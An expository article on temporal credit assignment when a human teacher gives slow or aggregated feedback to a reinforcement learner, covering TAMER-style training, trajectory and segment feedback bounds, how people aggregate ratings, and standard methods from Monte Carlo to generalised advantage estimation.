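# Assigning credit to individual decisions when a human teacher is slower than the learner

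## How a learner outruns its teacher

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that rates how things are going, and adjusts its behaviour toward what led to higher numbers. The number usually comes from a formula or a game score, but a person can also supply it by watching the agent and pressing a button for "good" or "bad". This lets people teach a machine without knowing how to program it. However, a person needs a fraction of a second to react and often much longer to form a judgement, and the agent may make dozens more decisions in that time. *Temporal credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each earlier decision contributed to a later result or signal. A slow human teacher makes this problem harder in some ways and, surprisingly, easier in others.

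In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a simulated car starts between two steep hills and must rock back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had nineteen people train the car with two keys, one for positive and one for negative feedback. The car chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual lag between an event and a person's response to it at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. By the time the trainer presses a key, the car is therefore one to five actions further on. Suppose the trainer sees the car back away from the goal to gain a run-up, which is the right move, and presses "good". If the car has since reversed its thrust, a program that credits the press to the current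 action will reinforce thrusting toward the goal instead of backing away.

### The terms, with a three-step example

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy task that can illustrate all the definitions. In a version with three choices, the agent picks *up* or *down* each time. Its first choice puts it on an upper or a lower track, and its later choices can't change the track. The upper track ends in a reward of 1 and the lower track in a reward of 0.

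A *state* is the situation in which the agent has to choose, and an *action* is the option it picks. A *decision*, or step, is one choice of an action in one state. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing, usually a probability for each action in each state; let this agent toss a fair coin everywhere. The *reward* is the number that follows each action. The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, often with later ones counting for less:

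$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the return from the start is 1 if the agent opens with *up* and 0 if it opens with *down*. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same win is worth 0.81 from the start because it is two steps away.

Returns depend on luck and on later choices, so the theory works with averages. The *value* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. For the coin-tosser (with no discounting), the value of the starting state is 0.5, while *up* has an action value of 1 and *down* of 0. The *advantage* is the difference between the two quantities,

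$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

or how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. Here it comes to +0.5 for *up* and −0.5 for *down*. On the upper track the state is worth 1 and so is either action, which leaves every later choice with an advantage of zero.

The opening choice determined the reward, even though it came first. The last choice on the upper track came just before the reward but didn't affect it, so a learner that credits its most recent choice will credit the wrong one.

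An action's advantage also changes with the policy. Once the agent opens with *up* nine times in ten, the starting state is worth 0.9 and the advantage of *up* falls to 0.1, even though the action has the same effect as before.

### Where the problem got its name

Marvin Minsky named the credit assignment problem in a 1961 paper. Part of the problem, as Barto (2019) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning*, is dividing credit or blame among the actions in a sequence when the reward for the whole sequence comes later, sometimes only at the end, as in checkers. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already begun to address this in the 1950s by moving its score for the current board closer to its score for the boards it predicted would follow. Sutton wrote his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), on the problem and later developed the temporal-difference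 algorithms, which refined Samuel's idea.

The informal idea of credit has changed little since Minsky. Pignatelli and colleagues list six later restatements of his question, all close to the original, but they also find that the field has no settled mathematical definition of credit. Researchers usually use action values instead.

### How far apart the rates are

Some learners act slowly enough for a teacher to judge each decision. Knox and Stone also had nine people train a Tetris player whose actions were the final placements of falling pieces. It made less than one placement per second, and the trainers could easily judge them one at a time. From this and from studies of human response times, Knox and Stone concluded that people can label each decision when decisions are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. They did not measure the rate at which labeling each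 decision becomes impractical.

Two later experiments lie well beyond it. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), people trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen image. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to do things like follow a ball. The table compares these with a more recent kind of learner, an agent built on a language model, which works through a long task turn by turn before anyone reviews the result.

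| Learner | One decision every | What the teacher sends | Decisions made before the signal lands | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris player | more than 1 second | key presses for single placements | usually none | Knox and Stone |
| Mountain Car | about 150 ms | key presses | 1 to 5 | Knox and Stone |
| Atari Bowling player | about 50 ms (20 frames a second) | about one signal per 25 steps | 40 to 80 | Warnell and colleagues |
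| TurtleBot | 33 ms | button presses worth +1, +4 or −1 | 6 to 24 | MacGlashan and colleagues |
| Language-model agent | one turn, of varying length | one verdict on a run of many turns | all of them | – |

Each count in the fourth column is the teacher's lag divided by the time per decision. For Mountain Car and the TurtleBot, the lag is an ordinary reaction time of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The lag is longer for Bowling because trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell, so their feedback typically came 2 to 4 seconds after the relevant throw or spin.

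A more diligent teacher still could not keep up with the learner. At 20 steps a second, one signal per 25 steps means a press every 1.25 seconds. Even with the teacher keeping up that rate for a quarter of an hour, most decisions received no signal of their own. Slowing the learner down is sometimes possible in simulation, though Knox and Stone warn that it may change the character of the task, but a helicopter in flight can't be paused while its instructor responds.

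### Delay, aggregation and silence

"The feedback is slow" covers three separate difficulties, and a fix for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The trainer's delay varies from press to press, so the learner can't correct for it by counting back a fixed number of steps. On the TurtleBot, the difference between a fast reaction and a slow one spans about eighteen decisions, any of which the trainer might have meant. Trainers can also delay on purpose. The Bowling trainers could have pressed sooner but waited to see the result, so their delay depended on how long the ball took to roll as well as on their reaction time.

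Even a teacher who reacted instantly would still aggregate many decisions into one signal. Somebody who presses "good" because the robot is heading for the ball is probably praising about a second of driving, which is roughly thirty decisions at 33 milliseconds each. This does no harm if every decision was "forward", but any pointless turns among them get the same praise. Warnell and colleagues expect each signal to correspond to several recent steps, whereas Knox and Stone assume that each signal targets a single step. Knox and Stone grant that this assumption "will undoubtedly be wrong at times", but they expect little damage because their method spreads the credit over recent steps anyway. That seems fair for a window of half a second, but not when one score covers an hour of work.

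Ordinary reinforcement learning has no equivalent of a trainer's silence. A game that gives no reward still returns a zero, and in the three-step task that zero shows that the lower track fails. A person who presses nothing may be content, undecided, bored or out of the room. In the Tetris study, most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could get the agent to play any better. A program that treated their silence as a zero would have started to unlearn the behaviour they were satisfied with. Knox and Stone therefore make no update when no signal arrives, and the method that MacGlashan and colleagues ran on the robot also leaves the policy unchanged. This is safe, but it loses information whenever the silence meant approval. It also means that a fast agent learns nothing directly from most of what it does. Trainers are also known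 to give less feedback as training goes on, and MacGlashan and colleagues point out that fatigue would explain this just as well as a deliberate reduction would.

### What the teacher meant, and what caused the outcome

Suppose a Bowling trainer sees nine pins fall and presses "good". The player had moved up or down to line up the throw, released the ball some sixty frames before the pins fell, and had one chance to add spin while the ball was rolling. The button press doesn't identify which of these decisions the trainer meant to praise, or which of them knocked the pins down.

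Finding out what the trainer meant takes different evidence from finding out what knocked down the pins. Studies of reaction times help with the first question, as does asking the trainer. The second requires comparing throws with and without the spin, or from a different starting position. The two answers can disagree. A trainer may be delighted by a clever-looking spin on a ball that would have hit the pins anyway, and a learner that correctly infers what the trainer meant will then pick up a useless habit.

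When an attentive teacher understands the task, the learner mostly doesn't have to work out which actions led to later success. This was the central insight behind TAMER, the training method that Knox and Stone introduced. In Mountain Car, the built-in reward is −1 for every time step until the car reaches the goal. Good and bad actions receive the same reward, so a learner with only that signal has to discover from whole episodes that backing away from the goal helps the car reach it. A person who understands that the car needs a run-up can press "good" while it is still rolling the wrong way. The trainer's feedback already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent doesn't need to add up future rewards. It can learn to predict the feedback for each action and choose the action with the highest prediction.

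The trainer's press still arrives one to five actions late and doesn't indicate which action it refers to, so the car has to infer that. It only has to consider a short window of actions, which is much easier than tracing a checkers loss back through the whole game, but the problem remains even when the trainer thinks ahead.

The teacher still has to be right about the consequences, and it remains an open question what happens when the teacher understands the task poorly. Human feedback on an action also depends on how the learner has behaved before. When MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog, the same step tended to earn praise if the dog had previously behaved badly and disapproval if it had behaved tolerably. That looks more like an advantage, which is relative to what the agent usually does, than a fixed judgment of the step.

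The arrangement depends on a teacher who watches the behaviour as it happens. Knox and Stone left open what should happen when part of the behaviour is hidden from the trainer or when its results take time to show. The Bowling trainers already faced a mild form of this problem, since they judged the throw by the pins. It is more severe for a reviewer who reads only the final product of a language-model agent's long run. If the verdict is "fail", the cause might be a misread instruction on the second turn or a careless edit on the fortieth, and the reviewer may have no idea which. It is also unclear what the reviewer meant. The reviewer may have objected to one particular step on a form that allowed only pass or fail, or may have judged the result with no decision in mind at all. In the second case, even a perfect model of human reaction times cannot link the verdict to a decision, and the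 learner faces Minsky's problem in full.

*Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2023) gives some reason to doubt that people can reliably trace a bad result back to the step that caused it. Participants moved through a grid looking for the most valuable of four targets, and received the main payoff only when they reached one. Their performance was then compared with that of several computer models. The model that matched them best used the simplest method, giving every decision in a run equal credit. Models that used temporal-difference learning started out worse than the participants but eventually overtook them. The evidence is indirect, because the participants were learning for themselves rather than teaching a machine, but it suggests that a teacher who sees only the outcome may give roughly equal credit to every decision that led to it.

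## What one score for many decisions can reveal

*Aggregate feedback* is one score that covers many decisions. Each score gives the learner very little information about any one decision, but the learner can recover a good deal more by comparing its records of different runs. How much it can recover depends on how the teacher arrives at the score. Most of the theory assumes that the score is a sum, with each decision adding or subtracting its own amount. This assumption makes it easier to learn about individual decisions, but people may not score that way.

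### A hundred decisions and one total

Suppose an *episode* (one complete run of a task) contains 100 decisions. Each is a choice between option A and option B, one worth +1 and the other −1, and no decision affects any other. The learner doesn't know which option is better, so it tosses a coin each time. At the end, the teacher reports only the total score.

The totals have a standard deviation of √100 = 10, and switching a single decision moves the total by 2 points. The correlation between any one decision and the total is therefore 1/√100, or 0.1.

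Suppose the learner studies the fortieth decision by itself, comparing the totals of episodes in which it chose A with those in which it chose B. After $n$ episodes, the correlation it measures has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a correlation of 0.1 is two standard errors from zero when $n$ reaches 400. Even then, a learner that treated all hundred decisions this way would probably pick the worse option in about two of them. It would need nearly 1,100 episodes for a 95% chance of getting them all right. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) makes the general point that when a learner sees only outcomes, any test of a single step must rely on how much the outcomes differ between runs where the step was right and runs where it was wrong.

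The other 99 decisions are what make this so slow. They act as noise when the learner looks at the fortieth alone, but the learner knows what it chose at each of them and can write one equation per episode:

$$y_k = x_{k,1}w_1 + x_{k,2}w_2 + \dots + x_{k,100}w_{100}$$

Here $y_k$ is the total for episode $k$, $x_{k,i}$ is +1 if the learner chose A at decision $i$ and −1 if it chose B, and $w_i$ is the unknown worth of option A at that decision. There are 100 unknowns, so 100 episodes with exact totals determine all of them if the episodes are linearly independent, meaning that no episode's list of choices is a weighted combination of the others. Random choices almost always meet this condition.

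A human teacher's total scores won't be exact. If the teacher's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, it takes about 200 episodes to put each decision's estimated credit two standard errors from zero when solving for all the decisions jointly, and about 500 when judging them one at a time.

Because every option is worth exactly +1 or −1, a cleverer method could work with fewer than 100 exact totals. But one total carries about 4.4 bits of information and the 100 unknown signs amount to 100 bits, so no method can reliably recover them all from fewer than 23 episodes. If the teacher sends a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of a total, each rating carries at most one bit, and the minimum rises to 100 episodes.

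### Decisions that always occur together

More episodes don't help a learner divide credit between two decisions that never vary separately. Suppose a Bowling player adds spin every time it throws from the left and never otherwise. From the scores, it can then work out only the combined worth of the position and the spin. Values of +3 and −1 fit the scores as well as +1 and +1, or −5 and +7, and more throws of the same kind would not rule any of them out. In the equations, the columns for the two choices are identical, so only the sum of their weights is *identifiable*, which means that enough data would determine it.

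Whether this matters depends on why the two always coincide. In the three-step task from the first section, opening with *up* always puts the agent on the upper track. The total of 1 could be due to the opening choice or to being on the upper track at the end, and no amount of data could show which. But opening with *up* is the best choice however the credit is split, so the agent loses nothing.

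The spin is different because the player could have thrown without it. If the position is worth +3 and the spin −1, throws from the left still do well overall, so the player will keep adding the harmful spin until it happens to throw without one. An agent that learns from totals therefore has to keep varying its behaviour, because playing every episode the same way only gives it the same equation again.

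### Learning from the totals of whole episodes

In most tasks, early decisions also determine which decisions come later. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, showed how to learn from totals in that case. Their agent sees its whole *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in one episode, but receives only the sum of the rewards along it.

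They assume that an action in a given state has the same average reward $r(s,a)$ whenever it occurs. This can cut the number of unknowns a great deal. A robot that turns left toward a ball forty times in an episode has one number to learn from all forty turns. With $S$ states and $A$ actions there are $SA$ unknowns, however long the episode is. The agent counts how often it visited each state–action pair in episode $l$, which gives $d_l(s,a)$, and looks for the rewards that best fit all the totals $y_l$ so far:

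$$\hat r_k = \arg\min_r \; \sum_{l=1}^{k}\Big(\sum_{s,a} d_l(s,a)\,r(s,a) - y_l\Big)^2 + \lambda\lVert r\rVert^2$$

This is ordinary least squares plus a small penalty, $\lambda\lVert r\rVert^2$, which picks out a single answer when the data don't yet separate every pair.

The result is an estimate of immediate rewards, so the agent still has to work out where each action leads by planning with a model of the environment. The practical version of the method uses Thompson sampling. The agent adds random noise to its reward estimates, with more noise where those estimates are less certain, and then follows the policy that would be best if the noisy estimates were true. This makes the agent try new combinations of actions while it is still uncertain, as the Bowling player needed to do with its spin.

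Efroni and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total reward the agent loses over $K$ episodes because it didn't follow the best policy from the start. For an agent that already knows how its environment works, their best bound on regret is proportional to $SAH\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. The bound on average regret per episode therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so it halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The algorithm that achieves this bound takes too much computation to be practical. Thompson sampling is practical, but its bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$.

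With a reward after every step, the best achievable regret is about $H\sqrt{SAK}$, even for an agent that has to learn how the environment works. The regret guarantee for an agent that sees only totals is worse by at least a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$, or about 7 in a task with 9 states and 5 actions. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a better method could close this gap.

All this depends on having a record of the trajectory. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, studied an agent that receives the total but never sees which states it passed through. They proved that in the worst case its regret grows at least as fast as $A^{H/2}\sqrt{K}$, even with only two possible states at each step. With two actions, the factor $A^{H/2}$ is about a thousand for 20 steps and about a million for 40.

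Sometimes a learner has only a fixed stock of past runs and can't collect more. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues that there is no inherent statistical gap between learning from totals and learning from step rewards in this setting, provided the stock covers the relevant behaviour well. Ren and Xie (2026) calculate how much more data totals can require in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy on a task with $H$ steps, a learner with one label per run needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs in the worst case, whereas the known lower bound with a reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. For a 100-step task, the extra factor of $H$ means a hundred times as many runs, which is still far fewer than the exponential number needed without the trajectory. Their worst case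 closely resembles the hundred-decision example. It is a fixed chain of steps with two actions at each, so the learner has nothing to discover about the environment and the whole difficulty comes from having a single label.

### Scoring an episode in segments

A teacher can also divide an episode into *segments*, or consecutive stretches of decisions, and evaluate each one separately. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) studied segments of equal length and found that dividing an episode this way helps a great deal if the teacher gives each segment a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but very little if the teacher gives each one a sum.

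For thumbs, they assume that the probability of a thumbs-up depends on the segment's total reward $x$ through the sigmoid function:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A total of zero gives an even chance of either verdict. The curve is steep around zero and flat at each end, where the verdict is nearly always the same. If no single step has a reward larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, a segment's total can be as large as $Hr_{\max}/m$. Du and colleagues prove an upper bound, up to a constant, on their algorithm's regret. The bound contains the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor very close to it. The table gives the value of $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$ when $Hr_{\max} = 10$.

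| Segments ($m$) | Largest possible total for a segment | Slope of the sigmoid at that total | $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00005 | 148 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.6 |

The flat ends of the sigmoid explain these numbers. Suppose a perfect episode is worth 10 and one mistake lowers it to 9. If the teacher gives one verdict on the whole episode, the mistake raises the chance of a thumbs-down from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 8,100, so the learner will see almost nothing but thumbs-up either way. If the teacher instead judges ten segments worth 1 each, the same mistake lowers one segment from 1 to 0 and raises the chance of a thumbs-down there from 27% to 50%. A few dozen episodes with the mistake and a few dozen without it are enough to notice the difference.

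Average loss falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes, so a learner with 148 times the regret needs about 22,000 times as many episodes to reach the same average loss.

Summed scores don't level off at high or low totals. Their regret bound is proportional to $SA\sqrt{HK}$, with the number of segments, $m$, appearing only inside a logarithm, and the lower bound of $\sqrt{SAHK}$ doesn't depend on $m$. More segments give the learner more scores, but each score covers fewer steps and reveals less about the whole episode. These effects cancel out because the learner only needs to find the policy with the best expected total for the episode.

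Du and colleagues' simulations with 100-step episodes agree with the theorems. When the number of segments per episode fell from 20 to one, regret rose sharply with thumbs-up-or-down feedback but barely changed with sum feedback.

This is consistent with Ren and Xie's extra factor of $H$ for a single label because the two results assume different kinds of noise. Du and colleagues add an independent error at each step, and many of these errors cancel, so the total for 100 steps is typically off by about 10. Ren and Xie allow any label between 0 and $H$ that is right on average, and such a label can easily be off by 50. A person who scores an hour of work on a general impression is probably closer to Ren and Xie's assumption, in which case several separate scores would be worth having.

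*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to tasks with too many states to list. It describes each state–action pair by $d$ known features and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The learner then estimates $d$ reward weights instead of a separate reward for every pair. The exponential factor remains with thumbs-up-or-down feedback, and the number of segments still hardly matters with sum feedback.

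Their lower bound for thumbs also contains a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, which reduces the benefit of very fine segmentation. If we include it, the three rows of the table come to about 148, 6 and 5, so most of the benefit comes from the first few cuts.

Liu and colleagues also let the segments differ in length. A segment's contribution to the relevant term of the bound rises exponentially with its length, so one long segment can undo the benefit of several short ones. With $Hr_{\max} = 10$, two equal segments contribute about 300 in total, whereas two segments with nine-tenths and one-tenth of the steps contribute about 8,100. Equal segments also had the lowest regret in their simulations. It is still unknown whether a better algorithm could gain from cutting at natural breaks in the behaviour, such as between parking and pulling out.

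Using a finer scale than thumbs up or down doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) studies scores with several levels, and the uncertainty in its reward estimates still grows exponentially with one of the model's parameters.

The simulated teachers in Du and colleagues' and Liu and colleagues' experiments followed the sigmoid exactly and never changed their standard. Human teachers probably do change theirs, as people did when they trained MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog. A teacher who expects more as the learner improves would keep the verdicts near the steep part of the curve, where they are most informative. One thumbs-up or thumbs-down per episode could then be more informative than the theorem suggests, although the learner would have to allow for the changing standard.

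### Whether people add up what they see

Some scores are sums over individual steps. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*, give the examples of the energy a car uses on a drive, the clicks an advertisement receives and the distance a robot runs. It is reasonable for methods that split such a total into a score for each step to treat it as a sum.

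It is less clear that a person's verdict works this way. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, point out that most work on learning from human evaluations assumes that people score each step independently and add the scores with equal weight. That assumption can fail even with a rational teacher, because a step's value may depend on what came before. In one of their test tasks, treasure is worth something only if the agent has already picked up a key. If the learner's description of the state leaves out the key, no fixed reward for reaching the treasure can fit the totals. The assumption can also fail because memory and mood affect how people combine what they saw. They used simulated scores, so their experiments don't show how often either problem arises with real teachers.

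Psychologists have studied how people combine moments into an overall rating, mostly by asking them about pleasant or painful experiences. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) describes a study in which Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short plotless films, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. Viewers rated their feelings continuously and then gave an overall rating. A weighted average of the most intense moment and the final moment predicted the overall rating well, and the film's length had no independent effect. Psychologists call this pattern the *peak–end rule*.

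Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined the results of many studies in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found a large and robust peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of the beginning, the duration or the overall trend. Ariely (1998) found a slightly different pattern for pain, where the final intensity and the trend over the second half mattered most.

A teacher who scores runs by their peak and end could easily prefer the worse of two runs. Suppose the first run has nine steps worth +2 and a last step worth −3, while the second has nine steps worth 0 and a last step worth +3. The totals are 15 and 3. In each run the last step is both the peak and the end, so the peak–end scores are −3 and +3, and the teacher prefers the second run. A learner that treats such scores as sums over all the decisions will give too much credit to the last decisions and too little to most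 of the others. More data would only make these wrong estimates more precise, because the learner would be learning which decisions move the teacher's score, and these need not be the decisions that caused the result.

But there are good reasons to doubt that the rule carries over to teaching. The people in these studies reported how an experience felt, whereas a teacher judges how well somebody else did. Zauberman, Diehl and Ariely (2006) report in *Hedonic versus informational evaluations* that people's preferences between sequences depend on which of these two kinds of task they are doing.

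The rule also has limits when people do rate their feelings. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* discusses several, including one found in a study of whole days that used three national samples. The average feeling, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted, best predicted how people rated the day, and they largely ignored how it ended. Their ratings were therefore much closer to a sum than the rule predicts. None of these studies asked people to score a learning agent, so we don't know how much weight a teacher gives to peaks and endings.

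A trainer's score may depend most on the result of the run. The Atari Bowling trainers mostly waited for the pins to fall before they responded, and a reviewer of finished software may have only the result to judge. A pass-or-fail score often behaves like a product of scores for each step, because one fatal mistake acts as a zero and fails the run, however good the other steps were.

Ren and Xie prove that learning from such verdicts can take on the order of $2^H$ episodes. In the hundred-decision example, a coin-tossing learner would get every decision right about once in $2^{100}$ episodes, and every other episode would return the same uninformative "fail". Their proof uses data from an agent no better than a coin-tosser. But an agent that already gets each step right 99% of the time passes a 100-step task in 37% of its episodes, and comparing its passes with its failures can reveal a lot.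 One verdict on the result is therefore much more useful for improving a competent agent than for training one from scratch.

Segments help here too, if the teacher can tell whether each one succeeded. With ten segments of ten decisions each, the coin-tosser would pass any given segment about once in a thousand attempts, which is rare but feasible.

Dividing a run may also change how people judge it. *Differential partitioning of extended experiences* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2003) reports four experiments in which dividing an experience into more parts weakened the influence of its overall trend and led people to weight the parts more equally. If teachers respond the same way, segments would bring their scores closer to the sum that the theory assumes. Du and colleagues' result that extra segments hardly help with summed scores does not account for this benefit, because it assumes that the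 teacher already adds correctly.

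## Standard methods for passing credit back through time

Reinforcement learning has several standard methods for working out which decisions in a run earned its reward. They differ mainly in how far back they send credit and how quickly. Researchers designed them for rewards that come from a game or a formula, so they make assumptions about timing that human teachers often break.

### Five rooms and one reward

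A small task makes the methods easy to compare. A robot walks through five rooms and makes one decision in each. In room 2 it can take a key or leave it. In the other rooms it chooses whether to walk along the left or right wall, which doesn't affect the reward. If it has the key when it leaves room 5, a door opens and it receives a reward of 1. Every other reward is 0. The state consists of the room number and whether the robot has the key. At first, the robot chooses each option with probability 1/2.

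Without discounting, rooms 1 and 2 have a value of 0.5, and the later rooms have a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. The advantage is +0.5 for taking the key, −0.5 for leaving it, and always 0 for the choice of wall. The learner starts with a value estimate of zero for every state.

### Monte Carlo returns

The Monte Carlo method waits until the run is over. It then moves the estimate for each state the robot visited toward the return that followed:

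$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$, here 0.5, sets how far the estimate moves. In a successful run the return is 1 from every room, so all five estimates rise from 0 to 0.5. The same rule can estimate action values, in which case the five decisions the robot happened to make all get equal credit, including its four choices of wall.

Further runs correct this, because the other wall does just as well. The correction is slow in room 1, where the return still depends on whether the robot later takes the key. After 20 runs, ten along each wall, the average returns for the two walls typically differ by about 0.2 through luck alone. An estimate's sensitivity to luck is called its *variance*. Monte Carlo returns have high variance but no *bias*, meaning they are right on average, no matter how wrong the learner's current estimates are.

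### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the end of the run. After each step, it compares its estimate for the state the robot has just left with the reward it received plus its estimate for the state the robot has reached. The difference is the *TD error*:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The learner then adds $\alpha\delta_t$ to $V(s_t)$. In the first successful run, the errors in rooms 1 to 4 are zero because there is no reward yet and every estimate is zero. Room 5 has an error of 1, so its estimate rises to 0.5. In the second successful run, room 4 leads to a state with an estimate of 0.5, so its estimate rises to 0.25. Room 3's estimate first rises in the third success and room 2's in the fourth, to only 0.06. The value moves back one room per successful run. The coin-tossing robot succeeds half the time, so it needs about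 eight runs before the reward has any effect on the room with the key.

In exchange, TD learning has lower variance. Suppose the estimate for room 2 has settled near 0.5. The TD error in room 1 is then close to zero on every run, but the Monte Carlo error there is still +0.5 or −0.5, depending on what the robot does about the key.

Updating one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*, and it introduces bias while the estimates are wrong. It also depends on the state containing everything relevant. If the robot couldn't tell whether it had the key, rooms 3 to 5 would look the same in good runs and bad ones. Their estimates would settle at 0.5, and one-step TD learning would assign the same value to taking the key and leaving it. Monte Carlo returns would still differ between the two choices because they don't rely on the estimates in between. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan,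 Dabney and colleagues, 2019) warns that when part of the state is hidden, bootstrapping can leave value estimates permanently biased or prevent them from settling.

### Between the two extremes

An *n-step return* adds up the next $n$ rewards and uses an estimate for everything after that:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

The $n$-step method is TD learning when $n = 1$ and, on this task, Monte Carlo when $n = 5$. With $n = 3$, the first success raises the estimates for rooms 3, 4 and 5, and the second also raises those for rooms 1 and 2. With a larger $n$, each update depends more on luck from later decisions and less on estimates that may be wrong.

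*Eligibility traces* get a similar compromise without choosing a single $n$. The learner keeps a number for each state, its trace, which records how recently the robot was there. At every step it multiplies all the traces by $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the trace of the current state. It then uses the latest TD error to update every state in proportion to its trace $e_t(s)$:

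$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\,e_t(s)$$

This method is called TD(λ). With $\lambda = 0.8$ and no discounting, the traces when the door opens are 1 for room 5, 0.8 for room 4, 0.64 for room 3, 0.51 for room 2 and 0.41 for room 1. One success therefore changes all five estimates, and the estimates for the most recent rooms change most. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives essentially Monte Carlo learning. The learner doesn't need to store the whole run, since the traces summarise it. Later work uses the same kind of trace with human signals.

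The table shows the estimates after one successful run with each method.

| Method | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 | Successes needed to reach room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| TD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 3-step return | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |

None of these rows singles out room 2. After one success the learner has no evidence that the key mattered more than the walls, so each method uses a rule of thumb. Monte Carlo treats all the decisions alike, and the others favour recent ones. On a task this small, every method's estimates approach the right values if the robot keeps trying both options and the learner gradually reduces its step size. The rule of thumb matters most when there are few runs to learn from, which is usual with a human teacher.

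### Changing the policy directly

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy itself, making decisions more or less likely according to the credit they receive. The direction of the adjustment is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy. The gradient term is the change in those numbers that would make the decision at step $t$ more likely, and $\Psi_t$ is the credit for that decision.

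REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, credits each decision with the return. The robot can have one adjustable number for each state, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability. With a step size of 1, the first success then raises the probability of each of the five decisions from 50% to 62%. A failed run has a return of zero, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Subtracting a *baseline*, usually the estimated value of the state, reduces the variance. With accurate values, the credit after a success is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in rooms 1 and 2, and 1 − 1 = 0 in the last three rooms. The three late choices of wall no longer get credit for a reward that was already certain. After a failure, the credit in rooms 1 and 2 is −0.5, so the robot now also learns from failures. The credit for the choice of wall in room 1 still varies with the robot's luck, but its effects cancel out on average.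 The baseline introduces no bias because it doesn't depend on which option the robot picks.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, go further and estimate the advantage from a fading sum of TD errors:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

This is *generalised advantage estimation*, or GAE. It computes a credit for each decision from the rewards of a run and the current value estimates, and the policy gradient uses this credit as $\Psi_t$. The value estimates come from the *critic*, a separate part of the program that learns alongside the policy. Methods that train a policy and a critic in this way are called *actor-critic* methods. The table gives the credits for one successful run, without discounting.

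| Value estimates | λ | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All zero | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
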